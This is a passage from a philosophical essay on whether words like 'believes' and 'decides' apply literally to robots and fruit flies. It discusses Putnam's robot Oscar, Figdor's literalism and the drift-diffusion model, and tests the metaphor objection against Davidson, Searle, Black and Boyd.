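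Putnam's next objection is that the meaning of a mental word must include its use in making reports, which the word's relations to other words can't supply. He says that understanding a mental word requires both a grasp of those relations and adequate training in using the word to report. A functionalist could add the reporting habit to the theory as another platitude, that people in pain tend to say they are. Putnam might object, correctly, that describing a practice isn't the same as being trained in it, but Oscar has been trained in it. And Putnam's requirement is about understanding the word, so Searle's reply to Bennett and Hacker applies here too: a baby with no training in the word "pain" can still be in pain.

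Putnam also asks what "state" means. If it means a physical state, then saying that Ana is angry implies something about physics, which is too much to read into an ordinary remark. If it can mean anything at all, then "being angry is being in a certain state" tells us nothing. Lewis chooses the wide sense. The state might be a pattern of neural activity, currents in a chip, or an arrangement of a huge number of beer cans, and it might not be physical at all. The definition is still informative because the state has to have the right causes and effects.

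But what we count as *separate* states matters for machines. Pelczar describes a variant of one of Ned Block's examples, in which a computer running a vast set of spreadsheets takes over from a person's brain. Each row lists a pattern of signals from the senses, the signals to send to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. The person's body moves just as it would have otherwise.

Suppose the engineers replaced the warehouse robot's program with spreadsheets like these. The new robot would also go round by aisle 9, but the open sheet alone would replace the map, the destination and the route. Pelczar counts Lewis among the functionalists who think that only the relation between inputs and outputs matters. On that view, the two robots would have an equal claim to beliefs. Yet the third platitude says that one state helps to produce another, and it is hard to find two such states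 in the spreadsheet robot. If we take that platitude literally, the original robot has a better claim to believe that aisle 7 is blocked, though nobody could tell the robots apart by watching them.

### Deciding about Oscar

Putnam rejects every argument on either side and concludes that the question whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". By "conscious" he means having feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits, so his conclusion also covers belief. We have to decide whether to treat robots as members of our linguistic community or as machines. If we admit them, we can find out whether Oscar is conscious in the same way we find out about one another, but if we refuse, nothing will count as his being conscious. Until we decide, the statement that he is conscious is neither true nor false.

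Like the nonsense view, this leaves the statement without a truth value. But Putnam thinks we understand the statement and could give it a truth value. He would prefer to extend our concept to cover robots. He doesn't say whether "conscious" would then have a new meaning, which would favour the technical view, or keep its old meaning and apply to something new, which would favour literalism.

*From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back* (Hensel, 2008) reports an example from Putnam's earlier paper on minds and machines, which suggests that a new use needn't change a word's meaning. Before people could write, nobody had a use for the sentence "I am a hundred miles away from you". Once they could put it in a letter, they had one, although none of its words had changed meaning. If "Oscar is in pain" is like that sentence, we don't have to decide what it means, because the old meanings of the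 words already determine what would make it true. The only new thing is that there is someone to say it about.

Hensel calls Putnam's conclusion a non sequitur. He argues that even if a decision is involved, there may still be good reasons for deciding one way, and that the failure of the arguments so far doesn't show that there is no answer. This is right. Fermat's last theorem, for example, was true throughout the more than three centuries in which mathematicians tried and failed to prove it.

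Hensel also argues that Putnam is inconsistent, because if psychology describes real states, and the same psychology is true of Oscar and of us, then Oscar has those states, presumably including consciousness. This argument is less convincing, because it assumes that a psychological theory fixes what "conscious" means, which Putnam argues against in the same paper. But Putnam did change his mind. Hensel quotes him in 1994 as saying that by 1967 he had come to regard the consciousness of an automaton as a factual question, and that the 1964 talk "contained an error".

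### Albritton's doubt

The philosopher Rogers Albritton commented on Putnam's paper at the meeting where it was presented. He began with Wittgenstein's remark that my attitude towards another human being is an attitude towards a soul, and that I am not of the *opinion* that he has one. Albritton thought that something like this was right, as was Putnam's main lesson about other people's minds, but he found Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote".

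Albritton's doubts were partly about Oscar himself. If we call a robot psychologically isomorphic to us, we assume a good deal about human beings, perhaps including that one set of laws covers everything we think and do. Albritton wasn't convinced that such a set exists. If it doesn't, nothing could be isomorphic to us in Putnam's sense, and we would have to ask about robots that resemble us less exactly.

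Albritton also questioned what accepting a robot would involve. He said that if one talked incessantly, we might "helplessly" accept it as a fellow member of our linguistic community. If we couldn't help it, we wouldn't be making the decision that Putnam describes. For example, the colleagues of Hanfling's Edward have never made a decision about whether he has feelings, and after years of working with him they may be unable to treat him as a machine even if they think they should.

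### Getting the decision wrong

If the question about Oscar has no answer until we decide, our decision can't be mistaken, but it can still be unfair or impractical. Philosophers have suggested standards for both fairness and practicality.

The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) gives a practical reason for taking a robot's words seriously. C3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*, reliably reports what it detects and usually does what it says it will do, so we would lose a lot by treating its words as noise. This is a good reason to act on what such a robot tells us, but not yet a reason to admit it to our community, because we also act on a smoke alarm's signal. C3PO has a stronger claim to membership than the alarm because it can talk about its plans and answer questions. Even so, a person could rely on all of that and still wonder whether it believes what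 it says.

Putnam's own reason is moral. He thinks discriminating against robots because their parts are hard would be as silly as discriminating against people because of their skin colour. He foresaw that robots might one day demand civil rights, and the Sentience Institute counts his paper among the earliest academic publications on moral consideration for artificial beings. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) similarly argues that an artificial being with no morally relevant difference from us would deserve similar consideration.

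But this reason doesn't fit well with the claim that there is nothing to discover. Racial discrimination is unjust partly because skin colour has nothing to do with whether a person can suffer. To say the same about hard body parts, we need to know that they have nothing to do with whether Oscar can suffer, and on Putnam's view there is no fact about that until we decide. He could say that we should treat Oscar as we treat one another simply because his psychology is the same as ours. That is a reason for the decision only if what matters is sameness of psychology, and someone who thinks feeling is what matters will want to know whether Oscar feels anything.

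How we talk about robots may affect how we treat them even if nobody makes a decision. Coeckelbergh (2022), in *You, Robot*, argues that the way we talk about robots and to them helps to shape our relation to them as well as representing it. A family that calls its vacuum cleaner "he" may be slower to throw it away. The word changes the family's relation to the vacuum cleaner but doesn't give the machine any new beliefs.

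Putnam's view also seems to give too much weight to membership of a linguistic community. Cats aren't members, and they still want things. Putnam could reply that we settled how to talk about cats long ago, whereas robots are new. But people settled it by observing what cats do, such as waiting by the door, without admitting them to a linguistic community. The engineers support their report about aisle 7 in much the same way, and they haven't admitted the robot to their community either.

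A decision could still make some statements about robots true. If we let Oscar make agreements and held him to them, he could borrow a bin, which Ziff said no robot could do. What we are prepared to hold him to partly determines whether he owes us a bin, but not whether he believes that aisle 7 is blocked.

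## Literalism: do mental verbs already reach beyond humans?

If neither a decision nor a list of commonplaces settles whether the warehouse robot believes anything, perhaps the nature of belief does. Some words apply to whatever shares the nature of the things people first used them for, even if those people knew nothing about that nature. "Gold" is the usual example. People long recognised gold by its colour, weight and softness, and some mistook pyrite, a yellow mineral, for it. Chemists have since found that gold is the element with 79 protons in each atom, and that pyrite is a compound of iron and sulphur. So a miner in 1500 who called a lump of pyrite "gold" was wrong, even if nobody around him could tell. The discovery corrected people's view of which things are gold without changing what the word meant, because they had always used it for that metal and not for everything that looked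 like it.

Saul Kripke and Putnam himself developed accounts of this kind in the 1970s, on which a word's range depends on what the word refers to, not on the cases from which people learned it. So chemists who thought water was an element were still talking about water.

In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor argues that mental words are open to the same kind of correction. We learn what vision is from our own case, but a mantis shrimp really sees, however different its vision is from ours. She doesn't expect science to find a referent for every mental word, just as no element in the periodic table corresponds to orichalcum, a metal named in ancient writings. If humans turned out to be the only things with psychological capacities, "the fruit fly decided" would still be literal, but false.

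### Pirouetting and rotating

In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, Figdor (2014) starts from sentences in scientific journals. Psychologists report that four-month-old babies prefer moving displays that resemble a walking person to displays of random motion. Neuroscientists report that a resonator neuron, whose voltage naturally oscillates, prefers inputs that match its frequency. She argues that we should take both reports literally unless somebody gives a good reason not to.

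One possible reason is that "prefers" needs a human subject. Some verbs do restrict their subjects. "Pirouette" literally applies to ballet dancers, so "the Earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor. "Rotate" is less restricted and applies literally to both the Earth and a pirouetting dancer. If mental verbs applied only to humans, they would behave like "pirouette", but Figdor argues that many of them behave like "rotate".

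To test this, she looks at how verbs are related. Whispering is a way of talking, and talking is a way of communicating. In WordNet, a computer dictionary that arranges words by meaning, such chains rarely have more than four levels. The most specific verbs, at the bottom, tend to be rare and to restrict their subjects or circumstances, like "pirouette" or "chamfer" (to bevel an edge). More common verbs are higher up and less specific. If mental verbs applied only to humans, they should cluster at the bottom, be rare, and sound metaphorical when applied to anything else.

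"Prefer" doesn't fit this prediction. WordNet lists four senses for it. The two rare ones, promoting one person over another and paying one creditor before another, require human subjects. The two common ones, liking better and choosing, have no such restriction. Tzeltal, a Mayan language, has a verb for eating soft things that doesn't literally apply to eating a carrot. English could similarly have had a verb for human preferring only, but "prefer" doesn't seem to be one.

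A humans-only rule also predicts that mental verbs will form classes of their own. The linguist Beth Levin sorted more than 3,000 verbs by the sentence patterns they allow, and her classes mix mental verbs with others. "Believe" is grouped with "declare", and "see" with "detect". This is limited evidence against the rule, because verbs can share a sentence pattern without accepting the same subjects. VerbNet, which expands Levin's system, also puts "prefer" and one sense of "believe" in a class whose subject linguists label the "experiencer". The label is grammatical and doesn't have to mean that the subject is conscious, but it is compatible with these verbs restricting their subjects by something other than being human.

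Figdor also cites an experiment in which people had to guess a missing verb such as "think" or "know". They were right about 10 per cent of the time when they had only the scene, the nouns, or both, and close to 90 per cent of the time when they also had the grammar of the sentence. She infers that these verbs carry little information about particular scenes or subjects. But people could also have guessed poorly without the grammar because thinking isn't visible in a scene.

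There is good linguistic evidence against a rule that mental verbs apply only to humans, but few of her opponents need that rule. They can say instead that the subject must be an animal, or at least alive. Babies, fruit flies and neurons are all alive, so even Ziff could accept every one of her examples.

Another objection is that "prefers" is literal when applied to neurons but refers to something different, as "memory" does when applied to laptops. Figdor answers that a sentence which joins two senses of a word usually sounds like a joke, as "the athlete and the engine are both running" does. "Babies and resonator neurons both prefer some inputs to others" doesn't, which suggests that "prefer" has not acquired a completely separate meaning. This test can't rule out a smaller change in meaning, because "the dog and its diet are both healthy" doesn't sound much like a joke either, although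 the dog has good health and the diet only promotes it.

### The same model for students and fruit flies

In her 2018 book, Figdor adds an argument from mathematical models. A model consists of a set of equations and a statement of what the symbols stand for. Her example, in *2. The Evidence*, is the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of sharks and cod rise and fall together. Scientists have since applied them to foxes and rabbits, and even to wages and jobs. They choose where to try a model, but whether it fits depends on the data.

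Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed for quick choices between two options. Suppose a student watches a screen of jittering dots and has to press one key if most are moving left and another if most are moving right.

1. She first takes in the display, which uses up some time before she starts to decide.
2. She then accumulates evidence. The total starts at zero, rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left". The display is noisy, so the total wanders, but on average it drifts towards the correct answer at a rate *v*. The harder the display, the smaller *v* is.
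3. She decides "right" if the total reaches a threshold *a*, and "left" if it reaches −*a*.
4. She presses the key, which takes a little longer.

If we choose units in which the noise has strength 1, the simplest version of the model gives these results:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*av*))

average decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*)

With an easy display (*v* = 1) and a threshold of 1, she is right 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. With a hard, noisy display (*v* = 0.25), she is right 62 per cent of the time and takes 0.98 seconds. She can trade speed for accuracy by raising her threshold to 2, which makes her right 73 per cent of the time but slows her to 3.7 seconds.

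In 2014, DasGupta and colleagues found that the model also fits how fruit flies choose between two strengths of an odour. *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions* describes a later experiment of this kind. Each fly received electric shocks while it smelled an odour at 10 parts per million. It then spent two minutes in a narrow chamber with the same concentration at one end and a weaker one, from 1 to 9 parts per million, at the other. As the model predicts, flies are slower and make more mistakes when the two concentrations are more similar.

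The model also separates the time a fly spends deciding from the time it spends on everything else. *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* estimates the time for everything else at about 1.3 seconds, roughly what a fly needs to walk to its turning point and back. Flies with a mutation in the *FoxP* gene took longer to decide than normal flies but were just as accurate.

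Figdor models her inference on the argument from analogy for other people's minds, which Putnam thought too weak to explain how certain we are that other people have minds. In her version, decision-making causes my choices, and scientists have a model that fits both my choices and the fly's. Either the model's terms, such as "decision time", stand for the same thing in both cases, or I am a special case. She prefers the first explanation because it covers everyone, and concludes that the fly probably makes decisions, though further evidence could overturn this.

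### Traffic and liquids

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, objects that a model can fit two things that differ in nature. Engineers use equations for the flow of liquids to predict traffic. The equations fit because speed and density are related in the same way in both, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. The equations didn't show that water is a liquid either, since scientists assumed that before they wrote them. Similarly, psychologists built the drift-diffusion model on the assumption that people make decisions, so its success with people is not evidence that they do.

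Drayson's traffic example is weaker evidence against literalism than it first appears. Traffic isn't a liquid, but it does flow, and the equations describe flow. This fits Figdor's view that verbs extend to new subjects more easily than nouns do. The example therefore doesn't settle whether "decides" is like "flows", which names what the model describes, or like "is a liquid", which requires something more.

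Neuroscientists disagree about what counts as a decision. The textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness* (2021) describes a decision as a provisional commitment that we can change and that needn't lead to any behaviour. A fly could meet that standard. But Brembs (2024) reports that the neuroscientist John Krakauer refused to call it a decision when someone starts walking with one foot rather than the other, because "decisions happen for reasons".

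Drayson also points out that scientists have other models of decision-making. In some, a person formulates a problem, identifies a goal, recalls the options and chooses a rule for comparing them. Others describe activity in particular parts of the brain. She says these models don't fit flies, and that this counts against calling flies decision-makers. Figdor answers that such models take an elaborate human thinker as the standard. Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model began with humans too, and that models of information processing aren't restricted to brains.

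Drayson is right that we have no special reason to think the one model is free of human bias. But her point about the brain is less secure. According to *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, the time certain fly neurons take to fire their first signal predicts how long the fly takes to decide, so the evidence goes beyond a match between equations and behaviour. It doesn't show that flies recall options or compare rules, but people don't obviously do that either when they judge which way dots are moving.

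Drayson's other criticism is that literalism doesn't require the meanings of mental words to change. Figdor thinks that human-centred concepts are giving way to ones in which humans are a special case, and compares the new uses of mental words with the change that the periodic table made to our concepts of matter. Drayson answers that we may simply be finding more decision-makers than we expected, with the concept we already had. She adds that our theories of mind weren't restricted to humans in the first place, and that functionalists are notorious for allowing that Martians could have minds.

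This is a good criticism, and accepting it would help the literalist. Finding gold on a new continent doesn't change what "gold" means. If "decides" had to change meaning before it could apply to flies, a critic could say that it means something different when we apply it to Ana.

According to Drayson, Figdor sometimes suggests that the models *determine* what mental words refer to. But if "decides" applied by definition to whatever the drift-diffusion model fits, finding that the model fits flies would no longer be evidence for a further claim that flies decide. The definition would also be strange, because someone can take six months to decide to leave a job, and nobody has shown that a model of split-second choices fits such decisions.

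### Has she assumed what she set out to show?

In *Cognition beyond the human domain*, García Rodríguez (2020) accuses Figdor of begging the question. He imagines a world in which humans live among automata that look and behave exactly like them. All the humans die except one, who doesn't notice. The survivor reasons that the others probably have minds, since that is the simplest explanation of their behaviour, but he is wrong. García Rodríguez concludes that simplicity can't show that something has a mind once we have seriously raised the possibility that it doesn't. The model can describe the steps in a fly's decision if we already know that flies make decisions, but it can't establish that they do.

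His example shows that the inference can fail, but that alone doesn't make it a bad one. Any inference that isn't a proof can fail in an unlucky case. For example, doctors who diagnose the simplest illness that explains all the symptoms are sometimes wrong.

*Reply to Figdor* (García Rodríguez 2020) reports Figdor's answer that the comparison with other minds only supports her main argument, which is from scientific practice. On her view, scientists who apply the model to flies assume that the flies are doing something cognitive, and this is how scientists extend models. García Rodríguez replies that he isn't criticising the scientists. They may assume what they like while they study a gene, but a philosopher who asks whether "decides" applies to flies can't use their assumption as the answer.

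He is right about whether flies decide. The practice is better evidence about what the scientists *mean*, because if they assume that flies and people do the same thing, they presumably intend the same word to cover both. They could still fail if there is nothing that both do.

García Rodríguez also proposes an alternative to the comparison with gold. All gold has the same atomic number, but he thinks mental capacities have no such shared core, only an open list of relevant features. The list includes flexible behaviour, a fit with psychological models, links to beliefs and desires, and conscious feeling. People have all of these features, while neurons have only some. He compares neurons with blackcurrants and cucumbers. Because blackcurrants are sharp and people don't usually eat cucumbers for dessert, they are not typical fruits, but they are as much fruits as apples are.

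Figdor replied that she doesn't believe in hidden essences for mental capacities, and that his proposal is compatible with literalism. He now calls it a literalist answer himself. The proposal explains why "the neuron prefers" sounds odd to most people without being false. But he doesn't say how many features something needs for a mental word to apply. If one is enough, mental words may apply far too widely, since even a vending machine responds differently to different coins. Without a shared core, scientists also can't correct our use of "believes" in quite the way chemists corrected our use of "gold".

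### The strongest rival

Figdor regards the technical view as her strongest competitor. If "decided" refers only to behaviour when the subject is a fly, she asks, what justifies treating a person like Ana differently when the same model fits both? She would accept that all talk of deciding is about behaviour, as long as this includes talk about people.

Figdor objects to the view that flies have only a weaker relative of the human capacity to decide, because it assumes without argument that the human capacity is the real one. We don't say that a mantis shrimp has inferior vision just because it doesn't see as we do. Defenders of the view would have to show that the features we associate with human deciding are essential to deciding, and not just to the way humans do it.

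*What do plants and bacteria want?* (Machery, 2020) offers a way to avoid that heavy burden. It argues that most of these scientific uses extend senses the words already have, some of which may be about behaviour. On this view, nobody has to invent a weaker capacity for flies. The usual reply about the robot Jimmy, who "saw" red, relied on an existing sense of this kind. *Why literalism is still the best game in town* (Figdor, 2020) rejects both Machery's view and Drayson's criticisms, and maintains that literalism comes out stronger.

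The philosopher Joulia Smortchkova, who reviewed Figdor's book, raises a different difficulty. The models were already very abstract when psychologists first applied them to people, so "decides" may have had a technical sense in the laboratory before anyone tested a fly. If so, psychologists mean the same thing by "decides" whether they are describing students or flies, but perhaps not what Ana's friends mean when they say that she has decided to leave her job. This seems to be the best form of the technical view, because it separates technical from everyday uses of the word rather than humans from everything else.

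### From flies to the warehouse robot

Figdor's cases are all biological, but in 2018 she wrote that this restriction is "empirical, not conceptual or logical", and that advances in artificial intelligence might soon remove it.

It is easy to build a machine that fits the drift-diffusion model. Suppose dust makes the warehouse robot's scanner unreliable, so the engineers change how it detects a blocked aisle. The program now keeps a total, adding one for each reading that suggests an obstruction and subtracting one for each that suggests a clear aisle. It sets the aisle's status to "blocked" at plus five and to "open" at minus five. This procedure is a version of the model in which evidence accumulates in discrete steps. If 60 per cent of readings are correct, the program gets the status right 88 per cent of the time, after about 19 readings on average. If thicker dust reduces the share of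 correct readings to 55 per cent, the program is right 73 per cent of the time and needs about 23 readings.

We learn less from the fit about the robot than about the fly. Scientists didn't know how flies choose, so a good fit was evidence of how they do it. The engineers already know how the robot chooses because they wrote the program, so the only open question is whether such a process counts as deciding. A literalist who says that it does in the fly needs a reason to say otherwise about the robot, and the fact that the robot isn't alive is a reason only if being alive matters to deciding.

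Drayson reports that Figdor allows exceptions. If the model happened to fit a body of water, we could have good scientific reasons to deny that the water makes decisions. But the robot's total depends on whether the aisle is blocked, and the planner uses the result to choose a route. So if the fly literally decides which smell is stronger, there is a good case that the robot literally decides that aisle 7 is blocked.

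The model gives less support to "believes", because it describes only how evidence builds up to a choice. The case for saying that the robot believes the aisle is blocked rests on the state's functional role after that choice, when the status stays on the map and affects the route, which the equations don't describe. According to García Rodríguez, Figdor herself denies that processes in neurons have the complex relations to beliefs, desires and intentions that human processes have, even though neurons fit a model of learning.

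We therefore have to consider each verb separately. *PLANTS SENSE. BUT ONLY ANIMALS PERCEIVE* does this for "sense" and "perceive", which people often treat alike. It argues that plants sense in much the same way as animals, but that perceiving something means sensing it as distinct from oneself, which plants can't do. A similar argument might show that the robot decides but doesn't believe, if someone could identify a feature that belief has and the map entry lacks.

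If "believes" works like "gold" and refers to whatever underlies human belief, the robot's map entry could be like pyrite, which looks like gold but is a different substance. The engineers would then have used the word in its ordinary sense and said something false. Functionalists hold that human beliefs have no hidden nature beyond what they do. If that is right, the comparison with pyrite fails, and the engineers' report is more likely to be true.

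A shared model could support the literal use of "imagines" in one sense. Some psychologists explain people's guesses about whether a tower of blocks will fall by supposing that they run many rough simulations of it. If a model of this kind also fitted the way the robot tests its detour, the engineers would have some reason to say that the robot imagines the detour in the sense in which people imagine what will happen to the blocks. But such a model predicts people's guesses and could fit equally well whether or not they form a mental image of the tower, so it couldn't show that the robot forms mental images.

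## The metaphor objection

Someone can accept everything Figdor says about babies and fruit flies and still think the warehouse engineers are speaking figuratively. The usual argument for the metaphor view goes like this.

1. "Believes" is literally true only of conscious beings.
2. The warehouse robot isn't conscious.
3. People still convey something useful when they say it believes that aisle 7 is blocked.
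4. So they are using "believes" metaphorically.

Kūlis, in *Lost in Translation*, takes a similar view of AI in general. He argues that descriptions of AI in human terms are metaphors, and that they bring in meanings nobody intended. For example, thinking of AI as human might lead us to consider rights for things that can't feel anything. He also cites a 2020 experiment in which people rated an AI assistant more favourably when its description suggested low competence, for instance by likening it to a child, than when it suggested high competence. The assistants performed equally well.

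The first premise is plausible for "is sorry" but doubtful for "believes", since nothing so far shows that the word's meaning requires a conscious subject. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A child who points at a whale and says "That fish is enormous" tells us something useful, even though no whale is a fish. She is making a mistake rather than using a metaphor, and the engineers might be making the same kind of mistake. To find out whether they are using a metaphor instead, we need to know what a metaphor is.

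### Three accounts of metaphor

Donald Davidson argued in 1978 that words have no special meaning in a metaphor. "Juliet is the sun" means only that Juliet is the sun, which is false. Romeo says it to make us notice things about Juliet, but what we notice isn't a second message in the sentence. According to *Davidson, metaphor and error theory*, even philosophers who believe in metaphorical meaning widely accept that Davidson discredited the idea that the predicate in a metaphor has two senses.

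If Davidson is right and the engineers' report is a metaphor, the report is false. "The robot believes that aisle 3 is blocked" is also false when the map lists aisle 3 as open. Yet the engineers accept the report and correct the second sentence. Davidson could say that the second sentence leads people to expect the wrong detour. It does, but the engineers seem to be correcting what their colleague said, not just what it led them to expect.

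John Searle held that a speaker who uses a metaphor says one thing and means another. Someone who says "Richard is a gorilla" means that Richard is unpleasant, and this can be true even though real gorillas are shy and friendly. Pereira and Moura (2008) report in *Máquinas e mentes* that Searle thought every metaphor has a literal paraphrase. So the engineers could be using a metaphor to say something true, perhaps that the map lists aisle 7 as blocked and the planner is avoiding it, which would explain why they correct one another. But if they always mean this by "believes" when they talk about robots, and their colleagues understand it at once, it may have become one of the word's ordinary meanings, as the technical view holds.

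Max Black thought a metaphor makes us see one thing through what people commonly believe about another. If someone says man is a wolf, we pick out whatever in human life fits our picture of wolves, and no literal paraphrase gives quite the same insight. If Black is right, the engineers' report is a metaphor only if it shows them something about the robot that a description of its program would leave out. A visitor might learn something this way, but "believes" seems unlikely to reveal anything to the people who wrote the program.

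When engineers say that a machine "believes" something, a critic who replies "that's just a metaphor" may mean either that the claim is false or that it is a roundabout way of saying something true.

### Analogies, related senses and dead metaphors

An analogy compares two things explicitly. The sentence "The robot's map entry is like a belief, because it lasts after the robot has looked away" is literally true, since it means only that the two are alike in one respect. Even someone who thinks no machine could believe anything can accept it.

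Many words have several related literal senses. Allott and Textor (2022), in *Literal and metaphorical meaning*, give the example of a book that is heavy and also available on Kindle. "Book" refers to a physical object when we say it is heavy, and to what the author wrote when we say it is available on Kindle.

They also give examples, partly from the philosopher L. J. Cohen, of words that lose part of their usual meaning without becoming metaphors. "I am cooking rabbit" isn't about a live animal, and a stone lion isn't alive, but "rabbit" and "lion" are both literal. So even if "believes" usually implies consciousness, the engineers can drop that implication without using a metaphor.

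A dead metaphor began as a figure of speech but no longer depends on one. We can understand "the eye of the needle" without thinking about eyes. Allott and Textor say that dead metaphors are not metaphors, just as toy ducks are not ducks.

On their account, a speaker uses a word literally if she intends to follow other people's use of it, and metaphorically if she relies on that established use but deliberately departs from it. So nobody can coin a simple word and use it metaphorically at the same time, because there is no established use to depart from. If they are right, whether the engineers are using a metaphor depends on what the engineers intend, and we can't find that out by asking whether the robot is conscious.

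### Testing the engineers' report

We can't directly observe what people intend by a sentence, but how they use it gives some evidence. We can compare the engineers' report with "the engine is sulking", a clear metaphor that a driver uses when her car won't start.

The driver's sentence can be paraphrased as "The engine won't start and I don't know why", which keeps most of what the driver meant, apart from the joke. The sentence about the robot can be paraphrased at least as well, as "the map lists aisle 7 as blocked and the planner is avoiding it". But it isn't clear what this proves, because Searle would expect a metaphor to have a paraphrase, Black would expect it not to have a complete one, and many literal sentences can be paraphrased too.

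A more useful test is what people say once they find out how the machine works. If a mechanic discovers that the battery is flat, the driver will drop the explanation that the engine was sulking. But if an engineer finds the status "blocked" in the robot's memory, she will take it as confirmation that the robot believes the aisle is blocked.

One test for metaphor is whether the speaker would deny the sentence when pressed. The driver would readily agree that her engine isn't really sulking, but the engineers would probably disagree about whether the robot really believes anything. An engineer who says it doesn't may have been speaking figuratively, or she may take "really" to mean "consciously" or be afraid of looking foolish. A post on the Blog of the APA (2024) points out that denying that we use "know" or "think" literally of AI leaves open how we *do* understand those words.

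The engineers' everyday denials are also awkward for the metaphor view. Suppose someone takes down the plastic film, the robot scans the aisle again, and an engineer says, "It doesn't believe that aisle 7 is blocked any more." On the metaphor view, the robot never literally believed this, so it was just as true an hour ago that it didn't. But the engineer is telling her colleagues that something has changed, so her denial must be a metaphor too, even though it is also literally true, like "no man is an island." This is possible, but it means that the engineers are speaking figuratively even when they correct each other.

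Does the sentence support the usual inferences? We can infer from "the engine is sulking" that it won't start and may need coaxing, but not that somebody has hurt its feelings. Barnden explains in *Metaphor, Fiction and Thought* that the hearer of a metaphor imagines a fictional scene in which the sentence is literally true, works out what else would be true there, and applies some of the results to the real world. In one of his examples, managers were getting cricks in their necks from talking up to the people above them and down to the people below. In the fictional scene, a stiff neck hurts and makes it difficult to keep turning one's head, so we conclude that the real managers are annoyed and find it difficult to continue these conversations.

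So the engineers' report could support inferences even if it were a metaphor. But it supports far more inferences than the driver's remark does, and the engineers can work them out from the program without needing a fictional scene.

One test is whether the same verb can describe a human and a machine in one sentence without sounding like a joke. "The driver and the engine are both sulking" sounds like a joke, but "The night porter and the robot both think that aisle 7 is blocked" is closer to an ordinary remark, and would be useful to someone who needs to correct them both. As the healthy dog and its healthy diet showed, a sentence can pass this test even if the word's meaning changes slightly. A literal sentence can also fail it. "The balloon and the price of helium both rose" sounds like a joke, though "rise" is the ordinary word for what prices do.

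The paraphrase test therefore doesn't distinguish the two sentences, but the inferences and the shared verb suggest that the engineers' report is more literal. Pressing the speakers on what they mean gives a clear answer about the engine but not about the robot.

Other kinds of evidence don't help much. A sentence can sound odd without being a metaphor. For example, "prime numbers are green" is odd, literal and false. Reading time isn't a reliable sign either. Allott and Textor cite a review by the psychologist Ira Noveck, who found that with enough background people can read a new metaphor as easily as a literal phrase.

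Grammar is no better guide to whether a verb is being used metaphorically, because verbs tend to keep their grammar in metaphors. In English, both John and the sky can blush all day. The Italian verb *arrossire* means something closer to "turn red", so neither John nor the sky can do it all day. We would therefore expect "believes" to have much the same grammar whether or not it is a metaphor, which limits what Figdor's evidence about verb classes can show here.

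Allott and Textor suggest a better sign, which is that someone who uses a word metaphorically isn't contributing to knowledge about the things the word literally refers to. For example, an anthropologist who studies complaints wouldn't start recording engines because somebody said "the motor complained". An engineer who thinks her robot belongs in a textbook on belief is using "believes" literally, even if the textbook's writers would disagree.

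### Thirsty lawns

Another of Searle's reasons for denying that machines literally have beliefs concerns intentionality, philosophers' term for the way a belief or a sentence is *about* something. He compared three statements: "I am thirsty", said by someone who is thirsty; "My lawn is thirsty", said of dry grass; and the statement that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty".

The thirsty person's state has *intrinsic* intentionality, because it is about drinking regardless of what anyone else thinks. The French sentence is about thirst, but only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. The lawn has no intentionality. We only talk as if it wanted water, and Searle thought that we talk about machines' beliefs in the same "as-if" way.

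Searle's best-known argument about computers describes a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with English instructions that tell him which Chinese symbols to write in response to others. As Pereira and Moura explain, the symbols he receives are questions and the ones he sends out are perfect answers, but he understands neither. Searle concluded that a computer likewise handles symbols without understanding what they mean. He also warned that if as-if intentionality counted as real intentionality, everything would have a mind, even water running downhill, since it behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom.

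Searle is right that we need some such distinction, but the robot isn't much like the lawn. Nothing in the grass stands for water, and the grass can't be wrong about whether it has rained. The robot has a map entry that stands for aisle 7, and the entry was wrong when the aisle contained only a sheet of plastic film. Searle could answer that the entry stands for the aisle only because the engineers designed it to. But then the entry would be like the French sentence, which he agrees *literally* means something. The robot would literally represent the aisle as blocked, and Searle would need a further argument to show that believing requires intrinsic intentionality.

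Dennett thought that no intentionality is intrinsic in Searle's sense. He held that our states are about things because of what natural selection fitted them to do, much as the robot's are because of what the engineers designed them to do. Even without accepting that view, we can see a difference between the robot and the French sentence. A sentence in a phrase book isn't a report that anyone is thirsty until somebody uses it. The engineers decided what the status "blocked" would stand for, but they didn't decide that aisle 7 would have it, and the entry steers the robot whether or not anybody reads it. This doesn't prove that the entry is a belief, but it makes the robot's case stronger than the lawn's or the phrase book's.

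### Metaphors that scientists can't yet replace

If we find out exactly how a machine works, we can describe it without mental words. But scientists often have to describe something before they know how it works, and the philosopher Richard Boyd argued in 1979 that they sometimes need metaphors to do so. A teacher who compares an atom to a solar system could give the literal theory instead. But when psychologists began to say that people store and retrieve information, as computers do, they had no literal description available. They used the metaphor to refer to something they didn't yet understand and hoped to learn more about. Boyd called such metaphors *theory-constitutive*.

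Boyd's examples apply computer words to minds, whereas the engineers apply a mental word to a computer. Their report isn't a theory-constitutive metaphor, because they already have a full description of the program. "The fruit fly decides" is a better candidate, since researchers started using the word while they were still finding out what happens inside the fly.

Allott and Textor are more sceptical about metaphors in science. They argue that a cognitive scientist who says the mind is a computer, but doesn't mean it literally, doesn't have a theory yet, only a suggestion about where to look for one. They acknowledge that other philosophers, including Stephen Yablo, think some metaphors are essential.

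Boyd can agree that her theory is unfinished. But he thinks a metaphor can refer to something real before the theory is finished, which lets scientists discover what that thing is and correct their mistakes about it. If he is right, "decides" could be a metaphor when researchers apply it to flies and still refer to something that flies and people share. Calling the word a metaphor therefore wouldn't show that the two have nothing in common.

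### Can a metaphor become literal?

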